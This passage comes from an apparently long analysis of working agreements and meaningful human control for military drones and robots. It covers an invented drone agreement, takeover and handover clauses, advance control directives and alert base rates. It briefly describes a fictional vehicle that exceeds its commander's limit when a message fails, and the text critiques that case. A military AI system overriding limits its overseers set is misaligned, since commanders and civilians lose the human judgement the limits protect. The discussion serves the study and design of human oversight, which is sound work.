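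An agreement's deadlines and fallbacks depend on how reliable the radio link is. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*, by van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, compares surveillance drones, a robot that helps a soldier search houses, and underwater vehicles that hunt for mines. A machine with a reliable network can take people's workload into account before interrupting them, but one with an unreliable network should send relevant information whenever it can. The underwater vehicles may have no contact at all, so their agreement has to cover unexpected situations in advance. An agreement for a drone over a village where somebody may jam the radio needs terms for both reliable and unreliable connections.

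### An invented agreement for the drone team

The agreement below is an invention. Its numbers illustrate how clauses work and are not recommended values.

1. **Tasks.** The drone plans its route within the area that the operator assigns. It may suggest labels for people and objects, but the operator decides which labels go to headquarters.
2. **Possible civilians.** If the software puts the chance that a person in view is a civilian at 20 per cent or more, the drone reports this to the operator within 5 seconds, with an image, its confidence and the time. If nobody acknowledges the report within 30 seconds, the drone withdraws to its waiting point and alerts the team leader.
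3. **Surrender and injury.** If the software detects raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped weapon or a person lying still, the drone alerts both soldiers within 5 seconds and keeps watching. This clause takes priority over the withdrawal in clause 2.
4. **Gaps in observation.** The drone gives two minutes' notice before it leaves to change its battery. If it loses sight of a person or building that the operator told it to watch, it reports the time at once and mentions the gap in every later report on that person or building.
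5. **Lost contact.** If the drone loses radio contact, it flies home. It stores any unsent reports with their original times and delivers them, marked as late, when contact returns.
6. **Low flight.** The drone stays above 100 metres over people unless the team leader approves a lower flight.
7. **Passing reports on.** The operator passes every report under clauses 2 and 3 to the team leader within 30 seconds. If the team has already sent headquarters a label for that person, the team leader informs headquarters within another 60 seconds.
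8. **Anything odd.** The drone sends a picture of anything it cannot classify. The operator tells the team leader about anything that seems out of place, even without being able to explain why.
9. **Changes.** Before the mission, the team leader may change the terms after consulting a legal adviser. During it, the operator may change only the sound and layout of alerts, and nobody on the team may switch off clauses 2 to 5. The software logs every change.
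10. **Limits.** The rules of engagement take priority over this agreement, which lapses when the mission ends.

The 20 per cent in clause 2 is a threshold for reporting and does not determine whom the soldiers may treat as a fighter. If the software gives a 15 per cent probability that a man is a civilian, he still has the benefit of the doubt in law, even though the drone sent no report.

The notice period in clause 4 is based on TRADR, whose software warned people when a robot's battery was too low for its task or when smoke would disable a sensor it needed. The firefighters found these warnings useful. In the case of the family in the warehouse, two minutes' notice would have let the operator ask for another drone, or at least tell headquarters that nobody would be watching the door.

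The withdrawal in clause 2 is harder to defend. It carries out a decision that a person made earlier, so it is a simple form of what designers call an advance control directive. This drone is unarmed, and leaving could deprive headquarters of its only view of a civilian just when it needs one. Withdrawing makes sense if the worry is a machine hovering over villagers with nobody paying attention to it, and it would be a much more obvious precaution for an armed drone. The team should choose a waiting point from which the camera can still see the person. If there isn't one, the team should consider having the drone stay and alert the team leader sooner.

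### One clause as a formula

Software needs a more exact version of clause 2 than a soldier does. Its first sentence can take the form of a conditional obligation:

O(drone → operator: report *x* by *t* + 5 s | *x* is in view at *t* and *p*(*x*, *t*) ≥ 0.20)

O stands for "is obliged to", and the arrow runs from debtor to creditor. The duty comes before the vertical bar and its condition after it. *x* is a person, *t* is a time in seconds, and *p*(*x*, *t*) is the software's estimate at that time of the probability that *x* is a civilian. The fallback is a second obligation, which applies if the drone sent its report at time *s*:

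O(drone → team leader: withdraw and alert | no acknowledgement by *s* + 30 s)

Writing the clause this way exposes a few problems that are easy to miss in English. The condition depends on the software's estimate, not on whether the person is actually a civilian. If the software gives a 12 per cent probability that a civilian is one, the condition is false, and the drone complies with the clause by doing nothing.

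The formula also applies at every moment *t*. Suppose the software updates its estimate ten times a second, and the estimate wavers between 19 and 21 per cent, above the threshold half the time. Read literally, the formula requires 300 reports a minute about one person, and no soldier would read clause 2 that way. The drafters could define *t* as the first moment at which the estimate reaches 20 per cent, and require another report only if the estimate later rises by 20 percentage points or the person does something different.

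The delays also accumulate. If a drone uses its full 5 seconds and then waits another 30, it withdraws 35 seconds after the trigger. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers almost 50 metres in that time, far enough to disappear into a house.

Finally, the drafters have to define "report". In KAoS, an agent complies with an obligation if the action has the status "performed" before the deadline, and the agent may delegate the action or carry out a plan that counts as the action. A programmer could therefore decide that a report is complete when the message leaves the drone, when it reaches the tablet, or when it appears on the screen, which is the only one of the three that gives the operator a chance to read it.

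### Precise and general triggers

In the beeping robot example, van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues consider replacing "beep" with "warn" in the policy. The robot could then choose between beeping and flashing its lights, if a separate vocabulary lists both as ways to warn. The more general rule suits robots with different equipment, but it leaves more of the decision to the machine.

Triggers work similarly. "Report raised hands" is easy to test, but it misses a fighter who surrenders by kneeling with his hands behind his head. "Report any sign of surrender" covers him in principle, but a drone can follow it only if someone has listed the signs. The general wording is still better for the soldiers, because they can see from it what the list is for and have a reason to notice when it is incomplete.

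Because the list is separate from the clause, a technician who deletes "white cloth" to reduce false alarms changes the agreement without changing its text. The KAoS researchers warn against something similar when they reject redefining "move" as a beep followed by a movement. Whoever has to approve changes to clause 3 should also have to approve changes to the list.

Precise triggers also help investigators, who can check whether the estimate reached 20 per cent. Under a general duty like clause 8, they would have to establish that a drone should have found something odd, which would be much harder. This is a reason to rely on clause 8 only for facts that designers cannot foresee.

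### Fixed and adjustable terms

The firefighters in Rotterdam wanted terms that varied with the mission, the task and the person. TRADR let them accept and change agreements on screen during a mission. There are good reasons to give soldiers some of the same freedom. For example, an experienced operator may want fewer pictures of unclassified objects than a new one. A participant in Yurrita and colleagues' workshop said, "You don't want to [get] an explanation for every click".

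Someone might change the agreement so that the machine no longer reports a fact the law requires. An operator who is tired of alerts might raise the threshold in clause 2 from 20 to 60 per cent, and the next operator might take over the tablet without knowing about the change. Timing notifications by workload carries a similar risk, because the team is probably busiest when a strike is near. A robot can reasonably hold back a routine update until a firefighter has finished climbing a ladder, but it must not delay a report that a man has raised his hands.

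Clause 9 therefore separates how an alert looks or sounds from whether it comes. The two overlap somewhat, since an operator who turns the sound down to zero has more or less switched the alert off. The team could set a minimum volume for the alerts in clauses 2 and 3 and have personal settings expire at each change of shift.

Machines can also learn to adjust their own terms. TRADR's software learned which tasks a team leader preferred to assign when a fire or another hazard turned up, and proposed them the next time. Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues were wary of going further, because people find it hard to judge how far to trust software whose behaviour keeps changing, so they had the team leader introduce the changes. This caution seems right for the drone team. If the operator dismisses ten consecutive reports of possible civilians, the software should not stop sending them as a result.

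A person also needs to be able to override the whole agreement, because only people carry the legal responsibility. But an override should suspend only the drone's actions, not its reports. If the operator takes manual control to avoid a power line, the drone should keep reporting civilians.

### Plain language and code

An agreement usually has two versions, the prose that the team leader approves and the code that the drone runs, and a small mistake can make them differ. The mistakes in this table are invented, but all are easy to make.

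| Situation | What clause 2 requires in English | What the drone does | The slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is exactly 20 per cent | A report | Nothing | The programmer wrote "more than 0.20" |
| A family is sitting in the open back of a truck | A report | Nothing | The image software treats the truck and its passengers as one vehicle |
| The operator has put the tablet down | Withdrawal after 30 seconds | Stays where it is | The tablet acknowledges messages automatically on arrival |

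KAoS reduces this risk by deriving one version from another. A policy writer builds an English sentence from pop-up menus, and the framework stores it in a formal language, compiles it into a form that the guards can enforce, and automatically keeps these versions consistent. That would probably prevent the first slip, because nobody would retype the threshold, but it would not prevent the second, which comes from the link between the word "person" and what the camera software recognises. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues make such links with "semantic anchors", which map the concepts in a machine's control software to those in the language it shares with the team, but somebody still has to check that the mapping is right.

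The most practical check is to agree on a set of test cases before the mission. The soldiers write down what they expect the drone to do in each case, including those near the threshold, and engineers run the software on the same cases. They repeat the test after every software update, because an update can change how the drone recognises people even if the agreement stays the same.

With a language model, the sentence itself can serve as the instruction, so there is no separate code that could come to differ from it. But the team loses the KAoS guard, which checks each action against the rule before the robot carries it out. Yurrita and colleagues instead assume that the model is technically capable of following the guidelines it receives. An engineer can't inspect a model's interpretation of "withdraw if nobody acknowledges" line by line, as they could the code for a 30-second timer. The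 drone team would do better to leave thresholds, timers and fallbacks to ordinary code. A language model could still help with clause 8, where the difficulty is recognising that something is odd, or explain to an operator in plain words why an alert has appeared.

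## Choosing between decisions made live and decisions made in advance

In the invented agreement for the drone team, the team leader decides before take-off that the drone will stay above 100 metres over people, but the operator decides during the flight whether to label a man as a threat. Drafters have to choose whether each moral decision on a mission will be made in advance or live, and this choice affects which facts people need and when they need them.

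Under real-time control, someone makes the moral decision as the problem arises. They can use current facts if the machine passes them on, but may have little time to think. Under prior control, someone gives instructions beforehand for the machine to carry out later. That leaves time to consult a lawyer or argue over a hard case, but the decision rests on predictions, which become less reliable the further ahead people look. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute changes.

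In a trial by the same researchers, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with dog-shaped robots. Some said that human control was important but should not mean having to approve many of the robots' actions, which is a reason to decide in advance. The participants also pointed out that missions seldom go entirely to plan, which is a reason to decide live.

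It can be hard to tell whether a machine is carrying out a decision or making one. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its operators chose only carries out their decision. A mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature must interpret slightly more, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat must interpret much more. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary. For drafters, this means a vague instruction can leave part of a moral decision to the machine, even if a person wrote and approved the instruction.

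### Five patterns of control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five ways for people to control a machine and what they need to know in each. The paper calls this selection somewhat arbitrary, since its scheme allows 27 combinations, but the five cover the main military systems under debate. The last column of the table applies the paper's analysis to working agreements.

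| Pattern | What people must know | What the agreement must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | What is happening now and whom each option would affect | Prompt reports over a reliable link |
| Distributed real-time | The same, but shared among a crew | Duties to pass facts from person to person |
| Prior | What the machine is likely to encounter | Facts before launch, limits on time and area, and a default for surprises |
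| Goal-based | Also how the machine turns a goal into actions | Examples of how the machine behaves, including in difficult cases |
| Teaming | When they are justified in relying on the machine | A record of its performance and rules on when to make contact |

The drone team mostly uses real-time control, which suits small reconnaissance drones with a single operator. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect the operator to be aware of ethical and legal factors as well as physical ones. So besides a map and a battery gauge, the screen has to show, for instance, that the next pass will take the drone over a family's courtyard.

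The Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles, is their example of distributed control. A pilot and a sensor operator sit together in a ground control station, often supported by a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each member may know only part of the situation, as long as the crew collectively knows all of it. This condition seems too weak. If the analyst recognises a building as a school but doesn't tell the pilot, the crew meets the condition, but the pilot may still fire. The agreement must therefore specify who tells whom. Van Diggelen and colleagues believe the Reaper's design preserves meaningful control because its crews are well trained, its video is sharp enough to check for civilians near a target, and its satellite link is reliable. These are good conditions for control, but they do not show how well crews shared facts in actual strikes.

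### The Harpy and the funeral

Real-time control may be impossible because the link is poor, the mission requires radio silence, events move too fast, or there are too many machines to supervise. People then have to imagine in advance every morally important situation the machine might encounter, an ability van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness.

Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of the Harpy, a munition that circles over an area in search of a target. A person specifies the signature of an enemy radar. By their account, the Harpy then searches for up to two hours without human intervention and attacks a radar that matches. They regard this as meaningful control because the person has to predict only two hours ahead and because the Harpy is not designed for unpredictable places such as cities.

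A short search makes prediction easier. Suppose events that the instructions do not cover occur at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that none occurs during a search of *T* hours is e^(−*T*/10), which is about 82 per cent for two hours and 45 per cent for eight. This rate is invented, and the real one would be much lower over an empty desert than over a market town.

But the signature identifies the radar, not the people around it. In two hours, a family could walk 10 kilometres, or a crew could park a mobile radar beside a clinic. If the weapon accepts no further instructions, nobody can fulfil the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The commander therefore has to apply the precautions before launch, for every place where a matching radar might be. The agreement should supply recent images of the whole search area, the locations of protected sites, and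 a time after which this information is too old to use.

In another example, a person at a base sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, along a fixed route that avoids sacred buildings. The person has made the moral decision, and the drone only carries it out. Then a funeral procession appears on the route. The drone has no instructions about funerals, so it would keep flying low over the mourners. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider this a failure of anticipation that could cause the person to lose meaningful control.

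A better map would not have prevented this, because maps do not show funeral processions. Someone who knew the village might have told the planners about the funeral. The planners could also have instructed the drone to climb whenever people gathered below it. That rule would cover weddings, markets and queues for water without anyone having to anticipate each one, but it would work only if the drone could recognise a gathering.

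### Giving the machine a goal

When planners cannot specify a machine's actions in advance, they can give it a goal instead, as a driver does by entering a destination into a navigation system. The driver doesn't need to understand the algorithm, but does need to know that the suggested route will use existing roads and obey basic traffic rules. The drone team's drone also works towards a goal when it plans its own route within an assigned area.

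Van Diggelen and colleagues contrast this with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny armed drones use facial recognition to assassinate political opponents. The operator would have to know whether the drone attacks when bystanders are near, how it treats people who look alike, and what it does when it cannot see a face clearly. They think no operator could probably know all this, and conclude that the weapon fails the standard. The operator also cannot simply trust the manufacturer's design choices, because the manufacturer knows nothing about the particular situation and has not made the moral decision either.

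The same reasoning applies to harmless-looking goals. The goal "keep watch on the house" does not specify whether the drone may hover outside a bedroom window. The test cases that soldiers and engineers agree on before a mission can help, because they show the soldiers how the drone interprets its goals as well as whether its code is correct.

### Teaming in 2026

In the teaming pattern, people and machines coordinate when necessary and otherwise work separately. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine two soldiers and two robots clearing a building. One robot finds a hidden compartment and alerts the soldiers, while the other detects an insurgent in a closet and guides them to him. The soldiers must stay ready to step in, but this takes much less effort than steering the robots. In 2025, van Diggelen and colleagues wrote that control based on such teaming was "not yet feasible".

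Some of their evidence is now old. Their assessment of language models cites a 2023 study of whether such models can reason about what others think. Military testing has also advanced. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that an F-22 pilot took control of an uncrewed YFQ-44A in early October. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several uncrewed aircraft had used software called Hivemind to fly in formation and carry out air combat tactics beyond visual range. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans to test how such drones work with crewed aircraft.

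These demonstrations show that machines can follow a pilot's directions in the air and coordinate with one another, but not that a pilot would be justified in trusting them to recognise a moral problem and ask for a decision, which is the ability that matters here.

Research on shared understanding is similarly mixed. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that people can coordinate effectively with a language model by learning what it knows and what its limits are, even though the model does not share their intentions. According to *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), teammates do not need identical knowledge, but the machine may also need a representation of the people it works with. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have measured shared understanding only in humans and have not defined it for machines.

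"Not yet feasible" is therefore too sweeping a judgment about dividing tasks and communicating about them, but it still seems right about trust in morally sensitive situations. Until there is better evidence, an agreement should state when the machine must contact a person rather than rely on the machine to detect when that person needs to know.

### Returning a decision to a person

An agreement that lets a machine act alone needs takeover clauses, which specify when a person takes a decision back from the machine. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) uses "takeover" only for transfers the AI initiates, but here it also covers transfers a person initiates.

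In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues describe both kinds. In one, a drone surveys an area at low altitude until the operator notices civilians on the screen. The operator then takes over and decides whether a thorough inspection matters more than the civilians' privacy. In the other, the machine detects that the situation is morally sensitive, but the operator still makes the decision.

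If the operator has to notice problems, she must keep watching the screen, which van Diggelen and colleagues call dull and time-consuming. If the machine has to detect them, she can do other work, but the machine may miss problems that nobody prepared it to recognise, such as the funeral. The drone team should use both methods. The drone would alert the operator when a situation on a list arises, and she could also take over at any time without giving a reason.

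An alert can arrive before a decision is due and still leave the operator too little time to understand the situation, as can happen when an autonomous car suddenly hands control back to its driver. Suppose a drone has been flying by itself for 40 minutes while its operator handled radio traffic. It then shows her armed men beside a school and gives her ten seconds to decide whether to label them a threat. She first has to work out which school it is, how long the men have been there and whether they are guarding it or attacking it.

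*Teaming up with information agents* (2021) puts a separate handover phase between autonomous and manual work. While the machine works alone, the person keeps part of their attention on it to prepare for a possible handover. For the drone team, the drone could hold a safe position during the handover phase, replay the last few minutes and show how much time remains. The handover would be complete only when the operator accepted it.

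The operator's attentiveness also affects when she steps in. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models the operator as overriding the machine only if human control has a cost advantage of at least *H*/*p*, where *H* reflects the cost of switching and *p* is her propensity to override. If *H* is 2, an attentive operator with a *p* of 0.8 steps in at an advantage of 2.5, while a distracted one with a *p* of 0.2 steps in only when the advantage reaches 10, which is four times as large. This model plausibly describes behaviour but is a poor rule for moral decisions, for the same reason that urgent reports should not wait until the operator is less busy.

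Drafters also have to decide whether an operator's silence counts as approval. For uncrewed boats, the naval study *Designing by Degree* proposes letting software carry out routine manoeuvres by itself but requiring human approval for dangerous or escalatory actions. Planners can lock critical tasks to human approval so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode during the mission. However, the detailed design also lets the software go ahead if nobody vetoes an action before a visible countdown expires, so an escalatory action could proceed because the officer was looking at another screen.

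That may be acceptable for a change of course to avoid a collision. For a moral decision, silence should lead to the more cautious action, and a locked task should require an actual response. The study warns that operators may become confused about who is in control. It presents the design as a concept, and only four naval experts evaluated its interfaces, two for the original patterns and two for the mixed one.

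### Limits on where a machine may act

Another way to make advance decisions safer is to restrict where the machine may act alone. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system made by Thales, can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use this mode only in open waters and against high-speed missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

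These limits remove many of the judgements that make other automatic weapons hard to control. A missile has nobody on board, so the system doesn't have to tell a fighter from a civilian. There are also fewer people nearby than in a crowded harbour, where the same gun firing at the same missile could cause much more harm. Permission to use the automatic mode therefore has to depend on the surroundings.

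Van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions under which a system behaves acceptably its *moral operational design domain*. They suggest, for example, that armed ground robots might be allowed on open battlefields but banned from towns, where civilians are more likely to be. For some systems no conditions would be acceptable, which amounts to a complete ban. Such limits let armed forces benefit from a machine where it is safe, but they work only if someone can tell when the machine has left those places.

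An agreement should therefore state the limits in terms that a machine or crew can check. "Open waters" could become a minimum distance from the coast and from the nearest civilian vessel. The clause should also require a report before the machine reaches the boundary, so that switching modes does not become a sudden takeover. A treaty is unlikely to set such limits soon. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a mandate to negotiate one and will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

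### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for making decisions in advance. It proposes an *advance control directive*, which commanders would use to authorise or forbid an autonomous military system's actions during a period when they cannot intervene. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, which records the medical treatments a person would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide.

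Well before the mission, a commander works with legal advisers, technical and operational experts, decision scientists and simulation specialists to test how the machine would behave in a range of scenarios. They decide which actions to allow, what should trigger them, and what the machine must not do. They also have to consider the consequences of doing nothing. Devitt gives the example of an autonomous vessel that could help people stranded at sea but would reveal its position by doing so.

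Simulation lets the commander experience these decisions at a human pace. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence system that reacts faster than anyone can follow, so that the commander could examine each step. They would speed up the simulation of a long, uneventful undersea patrol. If a 30-day patrol involved one significant decision a day, an hour-long simulation would present one every two minutes. Devitt also points to a war-gaming tool that makes sensors inaccurate and delays or corrupts messages. A commander could use something similar to see how a directive works when the machine has bad information.

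The commander who prepares the directive signs it and needs detailed knowledge of the machine. More senior leaders need a summary of its main decision points and limits. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, the higher commander should understand every directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for using the machine. Devitt argues that a commander who signs after receiving only part of the relevant facts cannot take full moral responsibility, much as a patient's consent may be invalid if doctors withheld important information. The engineers and advisers who know the machine's weaknesses therefore have a duty to report them during planning as well.

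The nine parts of Devitt's outline of a directive cover the machine's capabilities, its operating conditions, the missions it may perform, legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the division of responsibility, safety, recovery of damaged equipment, and records for later review. A machine that is out of contact can deliver those records only when communication resumes. They help investigators and the planners of the next mission, but arrive too late for the commander to change a decision.

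Devitt's chapter deliberately does not set particular legal or ethical requirements, prohibitions or operational limits, and it does not assess the risks of any actual weapon. Each country would decide a directive's exact contents and how much training commanders need. The chapter also leaves open whether the commander who signs a directive should be the one who later leads the operation. It offers a process for making and recording a decision, so a country could follow that process carefully and still approve an unlawful directive.

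The medical comparison also gives some reason for doubt. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that a machine will not depart from the original plan. The first point is a good one, but the second helps little, because keeping to the original plan may be the wrong thing to do if the situation has changed.

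A commander's authorisation also differs morally from a patient's consent, because the patient agrees to what doctors will do to their own body, whereas the commander authorises harm to other people who have not agreed to it. The comparison supports careful planning, but it does not show that a commander's signature makes the result acceptable to anyone else.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues, including Hussein Abbass, who also worked on the five patterns, use Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" for a different proposal. They want to extend mission command to machines. Many Western armed forces already practise mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission and the result they want, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" implies close supervision and an ability to intervene, and that this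 depends on communications an enemy can jam and may remove the advantage of a fast machine.

A fictional ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital illustrates the idea. From the three routes it offers, the commander chooses one that is partly hidden from the enemy. The vehicle must put concealment before speed and notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When it raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, when the message arrives.

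Hepworth and colleagues see this as the initiative a commander would expect from a good subordinate. The detour seems sensible, since 7 per cent of a 40-minute journey is less than three minutes and the soldier could have died if the vehicle had stopped beside the tree. But the vehicle also decided for itself that the mission's broader purpose could override a limit set by its commander. If an armed machine treated an order to ask before firing near houses the same way, it would make the decision that the order reserved for a person. A working agreement should therefore state which limits the machine may exceed when a message fails and which it must always obey.

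"Command" is a more accurate word when nobody can intervene, but the change of vocabulary does not remove the need for precise limits. A human subordinate can recognise that an order has become unlawful and refuse to carry it out, but a machine will do so only if someone has built in that ability and it works in the situation at hand.

### What nobody imagined

Directives and commander's intent face the same objection, that nobody can consent in advance to something they have not imagined. The commander who approved the route around the sacred buildings did not decide that the drone could fly low over a funeral. Saying that the approval covered the funeral would confuse failing to forbid something with deciding to allow it.

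A broader statement of intent only partly solves this problem. An instruction to "respect local religious life" would cover the funeral, but the drone would then have to make a moral judgement about what respect requires.

The objection is much stronger against advance permission to cause harm than against advance restraint. If a commander authorises an attack on a vehicle and a school bus pulls up beside it, the authorisation becomes dangerous. If the commander has told the drone to climb and report whenever it encounters something unfamiliar, the same surprise usually means losing only time or information. Restraint can sometimes cause harm, as with the people stranded at sea, so even a cautious default needs exceptions. Another partial solution comes from medicine, where a patient can appoint a trusted person to decide when the directive does not fit. An agreement could similarly name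 an officer with a working link and the authority to decide when the operator cannot.

### A rule for choosing

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommended in 2023 that people make moral decisions in advance as far as possible. In 2025, van Diggelen and colleagues advised designers to have a compelling reason before moving from simple real-time control to more complex patterns. The two recommendations are compatible because a team can discuss the options and the law beforehand and still leave the final decision until the facts are known.

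Drafters should choose between live and advance decision-making separately for each decision, not once for the whole machine. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists judgements that people should retain in military reconnaissance, including what the machine collects information for, which categories matter for targeting, how to treat uncertainty, who receives the results, and what the machine's classifications mean for later decisions. Drafters can ask three questions about each decision.

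1. **Is there time to decide live?** Add the delay on the link, the time a person needs to understand the situation and the time needed to choose. The total must be shorter than the time available. The person must also be able to cope with the number of machines.
2. **If not, can people predict what the machine will encounter until they regain contact?** If they can, they may decide in advance, within limits on area and time. The more harm the machine could do, the more certain the prediction has to be.
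3. **If neither is possible, what is the most cautious useful action?** The machine should take that action and make no new moral decision. If it would not be safe enough, the team should change the mission.

Suppose the communications link takes 2 seconds and the operator needs 18 seconds to understand a picture and 40 to decide, a total of 60 seconds. A man walking at 5 kilometres an hour towards a school 100 metres away will arrive in 72 seconds, which gives the operator just enough time to decide. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second from 10 kilometres away will arrive in about 33 seconds, before the operator can decide.

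Workload can be estimated in the same way. If each drone requires six two-minute decisions an hour, one drone takes 12 minutes of the operator's hour and five take all of it. The practical limit is lower, because decisions tend to come in clusters.

| Situation | Time to decide live? | Predictable? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone over a village, good link | Yes | No | Prepare beforehand and decide live |
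| Goalkeeper firing at a missile in open waters | No | Yes | Decide in advance, within strict limits |
| Unarmed underwater vehicle surveying a familiar, empty seabed | No, because there is no link | Mostly | Decide in advance and set a time to return |
| Ten drones over a town, one operator | No | No | Use fewer drones or more operators |
| One drone over a village, jammed link | No | No | Fly home and report the gap in observation |

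The drawback of this rule, as the last case shows, is that an enemy can drive the drone away by jamming its radio. A commander might reasonably let an unarmed drone keep filming from a safe height, if someone has decided beforehand that the intrusion on the villagers is acceptable. The commander should not let an armed drone stay and choose targets, because the jamming cuts off current information about the village, which is still just as hard to predict.

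## Presenting the facts and testing whether operators understand them

In the example of a man walking towards a school, the operator had 18 seconds to understand the picture. Whether that is long enough depends on how the tablet presents the picture and what else she is doing. A drone can meet every deadline in its agreement and the operator may still not know what it reported, because even the strictest definition of a report requires only that it appear on her screen.

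The operator needs *situation awareness*, which researchers divide into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. With the family that entered the warehouse at dawn, she reaches the first level when she reads that some people have gone in, the second when she realises that headquarters is considering a strike on that building, and the third when she works out that the family will probably still be inside at nine. She needs the third level to apply the proportionality rule, because the rule depends on a forecast of civilian harm. If her tablet shows the sighting and the request from headquarters in separate windows, she has to connect them herself, whereas a single message such as "Family entered 05:40, not seen leaving, strike planned 09:00" connects them for her.

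Workload affects all three levels. A busy operator may see an alert and dismiss it without thinking about what it means, while one who has watched an empty road for three hours may no longer be paying attention. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a collection of recommended practices developed with 49 experts and practitioners, advises designers to settle the trade-off between too little and too much information before they start building. It warns that small choices about what an interface displays can have "domino effects" on people's ability to decide.

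Operators can also rely on a machine too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting its advice without checking, or assuming that nothing is wrong because it has raised no alert. Under-reliance means ignoring advice that deserves attention. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, note that trust helps explain both, but that much of the older research assumed a well-defined task with one person supervising. A drone operation over a village is much less orderly. The same operator can make both mistakes on one shift, as simple arithmetic shows.

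### When most alerts are wrong

Suppose the drone takes 1,000 images in an hour, and 10 of them show civilians. Suppose also that the software detects civilians in 90 per cent of those 10 images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. A salesman could fairly call this software "90 per cent accurate" at finding civilians.

The system correctly flags 9 of the 10 images that contain civilians. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 images, so the operator receives roughly 59 alerts, of which only 15 per cent are right. False alerts outnumber correct ones because so many more images have no civilians in them. After checking a dozen alerts and finding shrubs and goats, the operator may reasonably conclude that the next alert is probably false too.

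By contrast, only one of the roughly 940 images that the software does not flag shows a civilian. An operator who never looks at these images will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, but she will overlook one in every ten images that show a civilian. The detector therefore encourages her to doubt its alerts and to trust it when it gives none, and either habit could lead to a civilian's death.

Changing the threshold replaces one problem with another. The table compares the original setting with a stricter and a looser one, assuming each alert takes 15 seconds to check.

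| Setting | Civilian images found | Missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Checking time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (finds 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% | 4 minutes |
| Original (finds 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% | 15 minutes |
| Loose (finds 99%, wrongly flags 20%) | 9.9 | 0.1 | 198 | 5% | 52 minutes |

Moving from the strict setting to the original one adds about 20 false alerts for each extra civilian image found. Checking them takes five minutes, which seems worthwhile if a strike may follow. Moving from the original setting to the loose one adds about 165 false alerts for each extra image, and leaves the operator eight minutes an hour for everything else. If she copes by skipping half the alerts, she will see only about 5 of the 10 civilian images, fewer than the strict setting would have shown her. The best threshold therefore depends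 on how many alerts a person will actually check, as well as on the detector's figures.

Photographing everything the drone flags again from another angle can make the alerts more reliable. If the two results were independent, both images would confirm about 11 alerts, and 77 per cent of those would be right. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a shrub that looks like a crouching child from the south may well look like one from the west. The second photograph would also fail to confirm about one of the nine civilian images that the software had found. The tablet should therefore show the confirmed alerts at the top and the others below, without deleting any.

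The share of correct alerts also varies by place. In a market where 300 of the 1,000 images show civilians, the same detector is right in almost nine alerts out of ten. An operator who trained there would learn to trust its alerts, and would then have to learn to trust them less on a quiet mountain road. The tablet could help by showing how many of the last 50 alerts were correct.

This count would also test whether the percentages the operator sees on the screen are accurate. Clause 2 of the invented agreement calls for a report when the software puts the chance that a person is a civilian at 20 per cent or more. If its estimates were accurate, at least a fifth of those reports would concern civilians. If only 15 per cent did over a long period, the software would be overestimating the chance in this area.

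### How advice and explanations affect decisions

Besides alerts, software may show operators a suggested label and an explanation for it, and a study of medical decisions shows how such advice can mislead people. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a November 2020 experiment in which seven health professionals assigned simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home treatment, with too few beds for everyone. In one round, software gave advice on each of 16 patients. When the advice differed from their own opinion, many participants took this as a sign to change their decision, and one reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best".

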